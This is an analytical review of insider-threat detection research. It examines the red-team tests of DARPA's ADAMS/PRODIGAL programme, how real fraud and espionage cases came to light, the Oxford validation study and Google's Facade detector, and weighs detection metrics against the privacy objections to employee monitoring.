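The company's identity is secret. It had about 5,500 computer users, and its monitoring software, SureView, recorded about 1,000 events per person on each active day. The company replaced names and other personal details with random codes, and researchers could use the data only in a closed facility.

CERT led the red team. Wallnau and colleagues, who produced the staged activity, call their method "drama as data". They wrote each test case as an episode of a fictional crime series, then looked for real employees whose jobs and habits matched the characters and blended the fictional activity into those employees' records. For example, a story about a corrupt system administrator would go into the records of an employee who did that kind of work.

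*Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) summarises the plots, some of which resemble famous cases. For example, the plot "Snowed In" first appeared in July 2013, a month after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about US surveillance.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Insider Startup | Three employees steal company files before leaving together |
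| Snowed In | An administrator who was reprimanded for reporting a security flaw takes a document about secret surveillance |
| Outsourcer's Apprentice | A developer pays a firm in China to do his job and spends the day browsing the web |
| Naughty by Proxy | A disgruntled employee visits questionable websites from her manager's computer |
| Panic Attack | A careful spy learns that a polygraph test is coming, panics and resigns |
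| The Big Goodbye | An office administrator organises a farewell lunch, which is innocent |

The red team inserted up to five instances a month, and none ran for longer than the month. The researchers ran their detectors before receiving the answers. Senator and colleagues put the base rate at about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days. That fits September 2012, when 13 people had staged activity on 98 user-days. October's counts were less than half as high, at 6 people and 44 user-days.

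### An AUC of 0.970 and three hits in 500

Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on those two months with different combinations of features, baselines and detectors. They report a best AUC of 0.979 on the October data, from RPAD, the detector that learns to tell real days from artificial ones, but their results also include an AUC of 0.981 for a detector that scores each person's whole month. These are the highest of many results, the lowest they list is 0.287, and a company would not have known in advance which detector to trust.

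They also counted how many staged user-days each detector placed near the top of its ranking. For September, three of the detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | AUC | Staged days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 1,000 | In top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 72 |
| File activity | 0.881 | 0 | 17 | 33 | 54 |
| Ambitious Leader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

RPAD had the highest AUC of the detectors, 0.970, but found the fewest staged days in its top 500. The detector with the lowest AUC found the most. An AUC of 0.970 means that a staged day outranks 97% of innocent days on average. But a month contains roughly 130,000 user-days, so about 3,900 innocent days still rank above a staged one on average. RPAD ruled out most ordinary days but sorted the remaining few thousand poorly. It placed 72 of the 98 staged days in its top 5,000, about 4% of the month, but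 only three in its top 500, about 0.4%.

Ambitious Leader, the detector for an insider who recruits colleagues, had the opposite strengths. It left half of the staged days outside its top 5,000, including 33 it did not score, which lowered its AUC. But 43 of its top 500 user-days were staged, a precision of 8.6%, compared with 0.6% for RPAD. Its top-ranked user-day belonged to a staged insider, and its top 100 included five of the 13 staged insiders.

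The better choice therefore depends on how many cases investigators can review. DARPA assumed that one operator could review 60 cases a day, so the top 500 would take one person about eight days. Ambitious Leader would be far more useful for a review of that size. The top 5,000 would keep about four people busy all month, and RPAD would find more among them.

AUC can be even more misleading for a detector that scores only some cases. PRODIGAL's fast replacement for local outlier factor had an AUC of 0.301 in September, worse than random ordering, yet five of its top 100 results were targets. It returns only high-confidence results, so most of the ranking that AUC measures is meaningless.

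The monthly detector with the AUC of 0.981 has a problem similar to RPAD's. It ranked October's six conspirators between 30th and 228th among the company's employees, so an analyst would have had to investigate 29 innocent people before reaching the first conspirator.

The scores also depended on what the red team staged. Senator and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "only as perceptive as the ground truth they employ". The staged thieves copied files to removable drives and made little use of the web. A detector for unusual file activity did well, while one for unusual web activity had an AUC of 0.477 in September. If the thieves had uploaded the files instead, the results might have been reversed.

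### Sixteen months of results

Goldberg and colleagues extended the tests to 16 months of data between September 2012 and February 2014, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios. The monthly AUC of the ensemble, PRODIGAL's single ranking from many detectors, ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. Twelve different detectors took a turn as the best of the month. These four months show how much the results varied:

| Month | Ensemble AUC | Best single detector | Its AUC |
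|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 0.932 | RPAD | 0.980 |
| November 2012 | 0.754 | File activity | 0.790 |
| May 2013 | 0.847 | A pseudo-likelihood density estimator | 0.972 |
| January 2014 | 0.843 | Isolation forest | 0.824 |

The density estimator that performed best in May 2013 averaged only 85% of the ensemble's AUC over all 16 months, so a company should not simply choose last month's best detector.

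Goldberg and colleagues describe the ensemble as within 5% of the best detector. In their monthly figures, this holds for 13 of the 16 months, including three in which the ensemble beat every individual detector. In the remaining three months, it fell short by between 7.5% and 13.4%. One of those was February 2014, when the best detector scored only the days it found anomalous, so Goldberg and colleagues question whether its AUC is meaningful.

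The ensemble's average AUC was 0.85 in both the first eight months and the last eight, although the later months included 15 new scenarios. This is good evidence that the researchers had not merely tuned PRODIGAL to the scenarios they already knew. It is weaker evidence that PRODIGAL would detect real insiders equally well, because the same red team wrote the new scenarios.

An average AUC of 0.85 also means that about 15% of innocent days, or more than 20,000 a month, ranked as more suspicious than an average staged day. Le and Zincir-Heywood's autoencoder reached 0.974 on release 6.2 of the synthetic CERT data. The detectors and scenarios differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that malicious activity is harder to pick out from real office work than from simulated work.

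Goldberg and colleagues then compared the ensemble with whichever specialised detector best matched each plot. The ensemble had the higher AUC in 37 of 40 comparisons. In June 2013, the red team staged three thefts by employees who took screenshots of sensitive documents. The detector for intellectual property theft had an AUC of 0.98 on one and 0.47 on the other two. The ensemble was much more consistent across these versions of the same crime, with AUCs of 0.99, 0.93 and 0.81.

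But AUC understates how useful specialised detectors can be, as it did for Ambitious Leader. Goldberg and colleagues found that these detectors often ranked the few days that best matched their scenario higher than the ensemble did, but missed most of the rest. An analyst who needs only one good lead per plot might prefer a specialised detector. The 37 wins therefore show that the ensemble is better at finding most of the staged days, though it may not find the first one sooner.

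Young and colleagues also switched off the specialised detectors before building the ensemble. This changed which other detectors the ensemble included, but its AUC stayed about the same. The algorithm had never included the specialised detectors in the final average, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful they would be to an analyst who looked at them separately.

### The Insider Startup

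In October 2012, the red team staged two versions of the Insider Startup plot, each with three conspirators. The staged activity in each version covered 22 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), spread over 12 calendar days. The first plot consisted of 527 events and the second of 468, about 0.5% to 0.6% of the conspirators' computer activity that month. On a day with staged activity, a conspirator's record contained an average of 21 to 24 extra events, compared with about 1,000 events in a typical employee's day.

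The red team kept communication within each trio to a minimum to make the plot realistically hard to detect. According to Young and colleagues, PRODIGAL could instead detect a surge in file activity, which the three conspirators shared roughly equally over five consecutive days. The first plot contained 151 file events and the second 148, so the surge amounted to at most about ten per person per day. Ten file events a day are unremarkable in a large company, but they can stand out against the past activity of someone who rarely handles that kind of file.

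PRODIGAL's best detector ranked the most suspicious day from one plot 17th, and that from the other 13th, among about 150,000 user-days. An analyst who started at the top would reach a lead on both plots within 17 reviews, after at least 12 false alarms. That would take less than a week at five cases a day, the number David Bader thought analysts could handle. This is impressive for such a small trace. However, the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the answers, and the papers do not give the corresponding ranks for the ensemble that analysts would have used.

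An analyst given a lead would also see only one person with an unusual day, and would still have to recognise a theft and identify two accomplices. Goldberg and colleagues expect that a later stage of analysis "would easily find the rest", but the published tests did not include that stage. The first plot included 19 text messages, which an analyst could follow from one conspirator to the next. The events listed for the second plot include only one email event and no text messages, so an analyst might have to look for other people whose file activity rose in the same five days. Many innocent colleagues with a shared deadline could fit that description.

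PRODIGAL could also find plots that involved no theft of files. In April 2013, the red team staged "Indecent RFP", in which two employees in an inappropriate relationship rig the choice of a catering supplier. All the staged activity was in their communications with each other. The best detector ranked one of their days as the most suspicious of the month.

### From suspicious days to suspicious people

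These ranks are for days, but a company has to decide which people to investigate. Reardon and colleagues tested simple rules for using the ranked days to choose people, such as flagging everyone who had at least three days in the month's top five. They tried about 300 combinations of rank and number of days on 21 months of data, which by then included 36 scenarios.

The strictest rules seem to have done very well. Flagging people who were in the top ten on at least four days gave an average lift of 114.556, and flagging those in the top five on three days gave 91.644. An analyst should therefore probably concentrate on people who look strange repeatedly.

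The evidence for this is much weaker than it appears. In one month, an insider from Snowed In was the only employee with three days in the top five, which gave that rule a lift of 1,374.667. Dividing this by 12 gives 114.556 and dividing by 15 gives 91.644, so both averages seem to come from that one insider, with zeros for the other months in which the rules flagged anyone. Requiring only one day above the cutoff gave average lifts between 1.6 and 6.8, depending on the cutoff. At a base rate of 0.2% of users, even the higher figure means that fewer than 2% of the people flagged were staged insiders.

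The fictional spy in the Panic Attack scenario was the hardest to find. The spy supplies a foreign intelligence service with secret hacking tools, works at irregular intervals, and avoids taking information out by email, printer or removable drive. The spy becomes careless only after hearing about the polygraph test, and accidentally lets a large number of documents leave the company. The best rule for this scenario required five days in the top 10,000. It caught one staged user but flagged 700 of the month's 4,286 employees.

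Reardon and colleagues give this rule a lift of 0.855, which is slightly worse than choosing people at random. That may be too pessimistic, because flagging 700 of 4,286 people to find one particular person would give a lift of about 6. Their figure probably includes the month's other staged insiders in the base rate. Either way, the rule flags about a sixth of the staff, which is more than any company could investigate. This weakness matters because a patient spy is the kind of insider an intelligence agency most wants to catch.

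The red team also staged three innocent episodes. One was the farewell lunch. In another, an employee sent research articles to a personal email account to read at home. In the third, a group of assistants planned a two-day strategy meeting with a round of golf. These episodes are the closest ADAMS came to testing whether a detector can distinguish malice from unusual but harmless behaviour.

| Scenario | Intent | Lift with its best rule |
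|---|---|---|
| Reading research at home | Innocent | 23.4 |
| Farewell lunch | Innocent | 12.5 |
| Insider Startup | Malicious | 11.5 |
| Strategy meeting and golf | Innocent | 4.7 |
| Outsourcer's Apprentice | Malicious | 2.4 |

The research reader had a higher lift than 26 of the other 35 scenarios. A high lift for an innocent person is a failure, because the rule singles out that person for investigation. Each innocent episode occurred only once, and the researchers chose the best rule for each scenario after seeing the answers, so the exact order means little. But the results fit a system that measures only how unusual people are.

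People with unusual jobs may have the same problem. Reardon and colleagues noticed that many of the people who repeatedly ranked near the top seemed to be system administrators or to hold other jobs that organisations consider high-risk. Ranking them highly could be useful, because an administrator can do a lot of damage. But they may rank highly because their normal work involves unusual computer activity, much as administrative staff set off a disproportionate share of ELICIT's false alarms.

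### What the staged insiders leave out

The researchers treated every real employee as innocent, so nobody knows PRODIGAL's true precision. Goldberg and colleagues say they could measure only how well it detected the red team's inserts. If 0.1% of the staff were malicious, as DARPA assumed in its call for proposals, the company had five or six real insiders, and any alert about them would count as a false alarm.

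This would hardly affect the false positive rate, but it could make the measured precision near the top of the list too low. RPAD's top 50 for September contained two staged days, a precision of 4% if the other 48 are assumed innocent. If three of those 48 belonged to real thieves, the true precision would be 10%.

The company's security staff could have helped answer this question, since they had their own version of PRODIGAL without any staged insiders. In the final report, Reardon and colleagues say they still intend to show the most anomalous people to the company's counter-intelligence analysts and count how many are of interest.

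Other features of the test probably made PRODIGAL look better than it would in practice. The red team's staged insiders made up 0.2% of users, twice the rate DARPA had assumed, which roughly doubled precision.

The staged crimes also had to begin and end within a calendar month. Goldberg and colleagues defend this limit by noting that, according to CERT, two-thirds of known insider scenarios develop in less than a month. That makes the test reasonable for typical cases, but the remaining third probably includes some of the most serious insiders, such as long-running fraudsters and spies like Ames and Hanssen, who were active for years. Slow thieves may also be rarer among known cases because they are harder to catch.

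How the red team built its insiders may have influenced which methods won. Reardon and colleagues had expected comparisons with coworkers to work best, and were surprised that comparing people with their own other days did better. But the red team made each insider by adding a few days of crime to a real employee's ordinary month, and comparing a person's days with each other is ideal for finding such additions. It would work less well on someone who has been stealing a little every week for two years, because that person has no clean period to compare with.

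The rest of the staged insider's record belonged to an innocent person. Real thieves might neglect their normal work, stop talking to colleagues or begin arriving early, which could make them easier to detect than the staged ones. Or they might adjust their ordinary activity to hide the theft, which the innocent employee had no reason to do. The test can't show which effect is larger.

The red team didn't know the technical details of the detectors, which makes the comparison between detectors fairer. The plots could still be inaccurate, because experts wrote them from field experience and from cases that had been discovered.

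The main defence of PRODIGAL's low precision is that the system only supplies leads for later stages of what Goldberg and colleagues call a layered process. Reardon and colleagues report that in 85% of the staged instances, the highest-ranked user-day had a lift above 10. At a base rate of 0.08%, a lift of 10 means that 0.8% of the leads are real, or one in 125. This is between the 0.5% and 1% milestones in DARPA's call, so the programme came close to what DARPA had asked for.

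A second stage with the same lift would raise the share of real leads to 8% if it had new information about the people passed to it, but the published experiments tested only the first stage.

### Simulated employees on a live network

The ADAMS red team wrote its events into the database alongside those that SureView had collected from real workstations, so the test did not check whether the monitoring software would have recorded a real theft correctly. *Simulated User Bots*, from Columbia University, describes a way to test the software as well. A company creates an account for a fictitious employee, and a program uses it on a computer inside the company's network. The program logs in, browses the web, edits documents and sends emails, with pauses based on those of real users.

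After a while, the program starts to misbehave. Its actions pass through the same sensors as everyone else's, so if no alert appears, the cause may be a faulty sensor or a wrong setting rather than a weak detector. The company can also repeat the theft more and more slowly to find the speed at which detection fails and how much storage and computing it needs to catch slow thefts. If the analysts don't know about the program, the exercise could also test whether they recognise a theft.

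The researchers had no company to try this in, so they used records of 63 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They defined the threat as abnormal computer use between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m., and measured it by counting searches, social media visits and file actions during those hours. They trained three kinds of detector on the records of 50 cadets. Then they took three of the other 13, none of whom the first detector had flagged as anomalous, and added anomalous behaviour to their records. All three detectors flagged all three cadets.

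This result shows that the researchers can deliberately make a simulated user trigger a detector, which was their aim. It provides almost no evidence of how well the detectors would find a thief, because the researchers defined the threat by the same late activity that the detectors counted. One detector, a Bayesian network, missed the altered cadets until the researchers lowered its thresholds, for example from 90 file actions to 50. Finding three out of three is also consistent with a true recall of only 29%.

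A simulated employee would also need a realistic history and realistic relationships. PRODIGAL's most useful comparison was with a person's own past, so the program would have to work innocently for weeks before it stole anything. It would also need colleagues who emailed it and expected replies, or a detector that analyses email networks might flag it for having too few contacts. The ADAMS approach avoids both problems by using a real person's history and relationships.

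No test on the scale of ADAMS seems to have appeared since. MITRE's 2021 experiment used a live corporate network but only 150 volunteers. In 2026, Yu and colleagues still described companies' internal data as "rarely accessible", which is why they built their simulated organisations. Because the ADAMS logs were confined to a closed facility, other researchers can't test whether newer detectors, such as transformers and language models, would have ranked the two startup plots higher than 17th and 13th.

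## Real cases and detectors in service

The ADAMS researchers could score their detectors because the red team told them which activity was malicious. A company, however, learns about its real malicious insiders only when somebody notices something, so case files mainly record how people notice them.

### How insiders come to light

The best recent figures are for fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. This table shows how the frauds were first detected and how long they had typically lasted by then.

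| What exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
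| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | Not given |

Tips exposed more than eight times as many frauds as both kinds of monitoring combined, and slightly more frauds were discovered by accident than by automated monitoring. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their reports exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds.

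But the 3% is a share of all cases, including those in companies that had no automated monitoring, so it isn't the recall of such monitoring. Suppose 200 of 1,000 known frauds happened in companies with automated monitoring, and it was the first to expose 30 of them. That would be 3% of all the cases but 15% of those in companies that used it. Both figures leave out frauds that nobody discovered.

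Monitoring seems to detect fraud faster. ACFE suggests that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, which matches the gap between surveillance (6 months) and notification by law enforcement (24 months). That comparison overstates monitoring's advantage, since the police probably hear mostly about frauds that everyone inside the company missed. Comparing automated monitoring (7 months) with tips (12 months) is fairer. Even that gap may exist because monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that show up early in payment data.

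CERT's case collection shows a similar pattern. *Spotlight on Insider Fraud in the Financial Services Industry* (Miller, 2021) draws on more than 1,600 analysed incidents and finds that audits were the most common way to discover fraud. Customers' complaints and coworkers' suspicions exposed many of the rest. Non-IT employees of the victim organisation detected over half of the insiders. In one case, a bank manager had been stealing from customers' accounts for five years when an illness put the manager in hospital. The manager could no longer conceal the thefts, a customer complained, and the bank ordered an audit.

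Channel Insider's *12 Important Facts About Insider Security Threats* cites CERT data on 191 incidents in financial services, 49% of which were discovered by non-technical means, so technical means account for at most about half.

A bank clerk's fraud may be easier to see in the accounts than in computer logs. Most detectors in this field look for something closer to file theft, and Miller describes one case in which technical staff noticed it first. The IT department of a financial firm saw an unusual number of files on an employee's machine and unusual transfers from it. The employee was planning to take trade secrets to a competitor or a new company.

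Logs seem to be much more useful once somebody suspects a crime. The Software Engineering Institute (2012) cites an earlier study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, where audit logs helped to identify the insider in 74% of cases. This is compatible with few incidents being first discovered through monitoring. When a customer reports a false entry in an account, an investigator needs only the list of people who changed that account, whereas a detector has to pick out the same change from everyone's activity that month.

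### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

People also raised the first suspicions about the three best-known American spies of the period before ADAMS, and records then helped confirm those suspicions.

In 1989, a colleague told the CIA that Aldrich Ames was living far beyond his salary. Ames had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The CIA began to look into his finances, but the inquiry stalled. The agency already knew that it had lost many of its Soviet sources. In 1992, its investigators compared Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his official meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that large deposits had followed the meetings. The FBI arrested him in 1994.

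The FBI identified Robert Hanssen by paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file on the spy. Its investigators expected the file to incriminate Brian Kelley, the innocent CIA officer they had pursued for years, but the voice on a tape in it was Hanssen's. Hanssen's brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, said he had told a supervisor in 1990 about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house. Hanssen had searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address. The system logged those searches, but investigators examined them only after he became a suspect.

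Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). In 1996, a colleague reported being suspicious of her, and a security officer interviewed her but did not pursue the matter. Four years later, the same officer learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent. He checked a few clues, including a trip to Guantánamo Bay, against the DIA's travel records and found Montes's name.

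Many loyal analysts visit Guantánamo Bay, so Montes's travel records became strong evidence only once the FBI knew that its unidentified spy had been there at a particular time. In Bayesian terms, this outside information raised both the prior probability that the DIA had a spy and the likelihood ratio for having made that trip.

In all three cases, someone close to the spy had raised a concern more than four years before the arrest. Nobody has published the number of similar reports about people who turned out to be loyal, so we can't tell how informative these three reports were or conclude from them that agencies should act on every one they receive.

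### Two recent cases

Nathan Laatsch's job at the DIA was to help catch people like Montes. He joined the agency as a civilian in 2019, held a Top Secret clearance and worked with its Insider Threat Division, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia (*U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*). The FBI began its operation against him in March 2025 after a tip.

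According to Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025), the tip concerned an email Laatsch had sent to an account associated with a friendly foreign country, objecting to the US administration's recent actions and offering classified material. An FBI agent posing as a foreign official replied. On 1 May, Laatsch left a drive containing Secret and Top Secret documents in a park in Virginia, and agents arrested him on 29 May when he arrived to hand over more. He pleaded guilty in August 2026. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027.

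Video cameras near Laatsch's desk recorded him copying classified information, starting on 28 April. The FBI had already been investigating for at least four weeks by then, so the recordings are evidence of the crime but not how the government discovered it.

In the other case, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, pleaded guilty to retaining Top Secret information and passing it to people who had no right to it. The Department of Justice reports in *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* that the information appeared on a social media platform in October 2024. Once it was public, investigators knew that somebody had leaked it and which documents to ask about, so their problem was far easier than a detector's.

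Both men worked in agencies that are supposed to monitor their staff. A 2011 US executive order requires agencies with classified networks to run insider threat programmes, and standards issued in 2012 require them to monitor what people do on those networks. Under a separate system, continuous vetting, the government runs automated checks on people with clearances, looking for events such as arrests and serious debts. It used to wait five or ten years between investigations.

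Two prosecutions can't show how well these programmes work. To measure their precision, an outsider would need to know how many innocent people they flag, which the government could publish, at least in broad terms. Measuring their recall would require knowing how many spies they miss, which even the government doesn't know.

### Who is missing from the case files

Case files cover only insiders who were discovered, and court records cover the smaller group whom the government then prosecuted. The Software Engineering Institute says many cases never reach court because they are hard to prosecute, the losses may be small, sentences are often mild, and the victim may fear bad publicity. It warns that its own fraud cases may therefore not be typical.

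The effect may be visible in how long frauds last. In CERT's study of fraud in financial services, an average of 42 months passed between the start of a fraud and its detection. The median in the ACFE survey is 12 months. Part of the gap arises because a few very long frauds raise an average more than a median. But prosecutors also have more reason to pursue large frauds, which tend to last longer.

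This bias could make monitoring look either better or worse than it is. A company that stops a thief on the first day may dismiss the person quietly, so monitoring's quickest successes may be missing from the court files. The files also omit everyone whom neither monitoring nor colleagues noticed, and those cases would count as failures of both.

Hindsight is a separate problem that affects how people interpret the cases they do have. Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) reports a finding of the ACFE survey in its title. The percentage describes people whom investigators already knew to be fraudsters, so it doesn't measure how well a detector could use red flags to tell fraudsters from honest employees. If 40% of honest employees would also show at least one red flag under the same scrutiny, a company with five fraudsters among 1,000 employees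 would flag about four fraudsters and 398 honest people.

Miller describes a manager who stole almost 50 million dollars over nearly 20 years and owned luxury cars, expensive jewellery and several homes. The manager told coworkers that the money was an inheritance. They had no particular reason to doubt this at the time, although the file now shows it was false. The manager also paid for some coworkers' tuition and family funerals, which made them even less likely to be suspicious.

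The study of 23 bank incidents also found that in 85% of them, someone else knew about the insider's actions before or during the crime. Such knowledge is stronger evidence than a red flag because it concerns the act itself, not the person's character. Managers had called only 33% of the perpetrators "difficult" and 17% "disgruntled". A company would probably gain more by making it easy to report a crime than by looking for difficult people.

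Espionage files also lack a comparison group. A database from the US Defense Personnel Security Research Center covers more than 150 espionage-related events, with 200 variables for each case, according to the Software Engineering Institute. It can show what known spies had in common, but researchers would need other data to compare them with loyal colleagues in similar jobs. The institute cautions that its own profile of bank fraudsters probably fits "a large number of individuals who work in this industry".

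### One known insider among 16,000 employees

Detectors are very rarely tested on real insiders. *Validating an insider threat detection system*, by Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues, reports one such test. A multinational technology company that had already discovered an insider let a University of Oxford team run its software on the company's old logs. The insider had confessed, and the company had prosecuted.

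The company had 16,000 employees. Its file-access logs contained more than 750,000 entries a day, which was too many for the available hardware, so the team kept only the entries from logged-in users, about 44,000 a day. The software counted how each employee used files and used principal component analysis to compress the counts into two or three combined measures. It then measured how far each day deviated from the employee's usual days. A deviation of more than four units triggered a red alert, and one between three and four triggered an orange alert.

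The team first tried the software on data from December 2014, when the insider was no longer active. It produced about 4,000 alerts on 3,000 employees, roughly 1,000 of them red. After talking to the company's head of security about past incidents, the team added new features, which reduced the total number of alerts to about 2,700 and the red alerts to 297.

The decisive test used logs from September and October 2014, when the insider was stealing or otherwise misusing files (the company did not tell the team which). This time the software produced 129,797 alerts on 4,129 people, and 42,420 of the alerts were red. That is more than 2,000 alerts a day, so the company would have needed about 36 operators to read them all at DARPA's assumed rate of 60 reviews per operator per day.

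The software flagged the insider, but only with orange alerts, so a company whose 12 operators read only red alerts would have missed them.

On 29 September, the insider set off all 12 types of alert that the software could produce, including alerts for unusual hours, an unusual number of new files and behaviour unlike that of others in the same role. People with any alerts averaged about half an alert a day. Agrafiotis and colleagues report that no other employee set off so many different types in such a short time. Ranking people by the number of alert types they set off in one day would therefore have put the insider at or near the top.

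This result is encouraging, and it comes from a real crime rather than a scenario designed by researchers. But the team noticed the pattern in the alerts of someone they already knew to be guilty. A fair test would apply the same rule, unchanged, to other insiders. The paper's conclusion also reports "a small number of false-positive alerts", which is hard to reconcile with alerts on a quarter of the workforce.

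### Google's Facade

Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018. Unlike most detectors in the research literature, it scores single events instead of whole days (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). An event is one person opening one resource, such as a document, a database table or an internal website.

The program describes the person by job type, length of employment and colleagues, whom it infers from shared meetings, code reviews, managers and budgets. It describes the resource by who has opened it before, not by its contents. Neural networks turn each description into a vector, and the anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two vectors. This distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

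Google can train the networks without examples of malicious insiders. For each real event, the program makes ten artificial ones by pairing a person with a resource that somebody else opened. The networks learn to place the person and the resource close together in real pairs and far apart in artificial pairs. PRODIGAL created artificial anomalies in a similar way, but by combining counts from different days.

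Under ideal conditions, Kantchelian and colleagues prove that this training ranks events by the following ratio, with the lowest values the most suspicious:

P(resource | person's context) ÷ P(resource)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a company's accesses is to the designs for an unreleased phone. For an engineer on the phone project, the rate is 1 in 100, so the ratio of the engineer's rate to the company's is 100. For someone who sells advertising, the rate is 1 in a million and the ratio is 0.01, so the salesperson's access ranks as far more suspicious. Under this measure, neither a rarely opened document nor an unusual job is suspicious in itself, which should help with the false alarms that earlier detectors raised about administrators and office staff.

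Facade then reduces the number of alerts in two ways. It drops an event if several people with similar colleagues opened similar resources at about the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason. That assumption is reasonable for most work but less so for a conspiracy within one team, like the three-person plots in ADAMS. Facade also combines each person's events over seven days by grouping similar events and summing the highest score from each group. Opening 100 near-identical pages therefore counts about as much as opening one, while several different kinds of odd access raise the total.

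For the test, 15 employees, most of them software engineers, volunteered to act as attackers for two weeks. They chose among four goals: inside information about a media platform, plans for a new device, AI research or undisclosed security flaws. Google did not tell them which files to look for or how to find them. They used their own accounts and took nothing out of the company. Investigators later matched 980 events in the logs to the attacks. This table combines the published rates with the company's roughly 10 billion events a year, a total that excludes repeats.

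| What analysts check | Approximate workload per day | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 events in a million | 82 events | The first attack event |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 274 events | Four events, all from the new-device attacks |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2,740 events | Events from three of the four kinds of attack |
| Ten highest-ranked people | 10 people | 3 to 4 of the 15 attackers |

The abstract emphasises a false positive rate as low as 0.0003%. At that rate, an analyst would find only the highest-ranked of the 980 attack events, a recall of about 0.1%. Low recall by event matters less than it seems, because one event can lead an investigator to the rest. But even at this rate, analysts would have to read about 82 events a day, and Google considers continuous review of single events too expensive.

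Ranking people works much better. At ten audits a day, analysts would investigate about 140 people in two weeks and find three or four attackers, a precision of 2% to 3%. That is higher than DARPA's top milestone of 1%, even though attackers were much rarer in this workforce than DARPA assumed. This is probably the best published result for a detector running on a real company's logs.

The same result means 11 or 12 of the 15 attackers went undetected. With so few attackers, the true recall could be from about 4% to 55%, and the uncertainty is even greater because some of them worked together. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that low recall is a necessary trade-off because analysts overwhelmed by false alarms would stop using the system.

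A more serious limitation is that Google asked the volunteers to look for information outside their normal work, which is what Facade measures. According to the paper, Facade can't detect employees who misuse files directly relevant to their jobs, and Google relies on other defences against them. Yet engineers and salespeople who steal intellectual property often take material they handle every day. Helen Marsh's drawings would get a high ratio and a low anomaly score, whatever she planned to do with them.

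A Facade model trained on data that ended a year before the attacks did about as well at the top of the ranking as a newly trained one, so Google does not need to retrain it after every reorganisation. Facade also still ranked some of the staged events in the top 1 in 100,000 when its training data contained up to four copies of the attacks labelled as innocent.

Kantchelian and colleagues also report that Facade uncovered "multiple high-profile but previously unknown and unsuspected malicious events" in its first weeks of use. This is the most direct evidence that a detector in service can find real attackers nobody was looking for. But the paper gives neither the number of cases nor the number of people analysts investigated to find them, so nobody outside Google can calculate Facade's precision from this result.

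### Counting the insiders nobody found

Goldberg and colleagues publish no detection results from the version of PRODIGAL built for the company's security staff, which ran without staged insiders. They could not have measured its true precision or recall from its rankings alone, because nobody knew which employees were malicious.

Precision is easier to estimate than recall. If analysts thoroughly investigate everyone in a detector's top 100 and find two thieves, its precision is at least 2%. To measure recall the same way, they would have to investigate everyone else too.

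In principle, a company could estimate the number of missed insiders from the overlap between two ways of finding them. Biologists count fish in a lake like this, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch have marks. If tips expose 40 thieves, a detector flags 10, and 4 appear in both groups, the estimate is

40 × 10 ÷ 4 = 100 thieves

The two methods together found 46, so about 54 would still be unknown. This estimate holds only if a thief whom colleagues miss is as easy for the detector to catch as any other. If careful thieves escape both, the true number is higher. The ACFE survey doesn't give the overlap because its table shows only what exposed each fraud first.

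More practically, a company could repeat the Oxford team's check whenever an insider comes to light by other means. If a colleague's tip exposes a thief, for example, the company could look up where its detector had ranked that person in the preceding months. After 30 or 40 such cases, it would have a useful estimate of the detector's recall, but only for insiders whom people eventually notice.

### Objections to monitoring

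The basic objection to this monitoring is that it is disproportionate, because a company records what thousands of innocent people read, write and print to look for a handful of malicious insiders. Employees can rarely refuse without giving up the job, so their consent means little. The records can also reveal an illness, a friendship or a search for other work, and a manager might be tempted to use them for purposes unrelated to security.

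Organisations reply that they can limit what they collect and who sees it. In the Oxford trial, the logs never left the company's network, and codes replaced employees' names and roles. The researchers never saw the data. The company's head of security ran their software and sent back only totals, plus the dates and types of the alerts on the known insider. Google says that Facade does not use data from personal accounts or general browsing, and ignores meetings marked as private. Google also publishes the method inside the company and checks that certain categories of employees are not over-represented among the people flagged.

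These safeguards answer part of the objection by limiting idle curiosity and keeping the most intimate information out of the system. But anonymity can last only until an analyst wants to investigate, because somebody then has to match the code to a name. The people who can do this are insiders too, as Laatsch's job at the DIA shows. Google's check for bias is a good idea, but Kantchelian and colleagues don't name the categories or give any figures, so employees have to take the result on trust.

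Protecting privacy also makes detection harder. Agrafiotis and colleagues consider email content a rich source of information but found it extremely hard to get, for legal and ethical reasons. Without it, a detector may lack the message from a manager that explains why an employee copied a folder. More surveillance could therefore clear some innocent people, but it would mean reading everyone's email.

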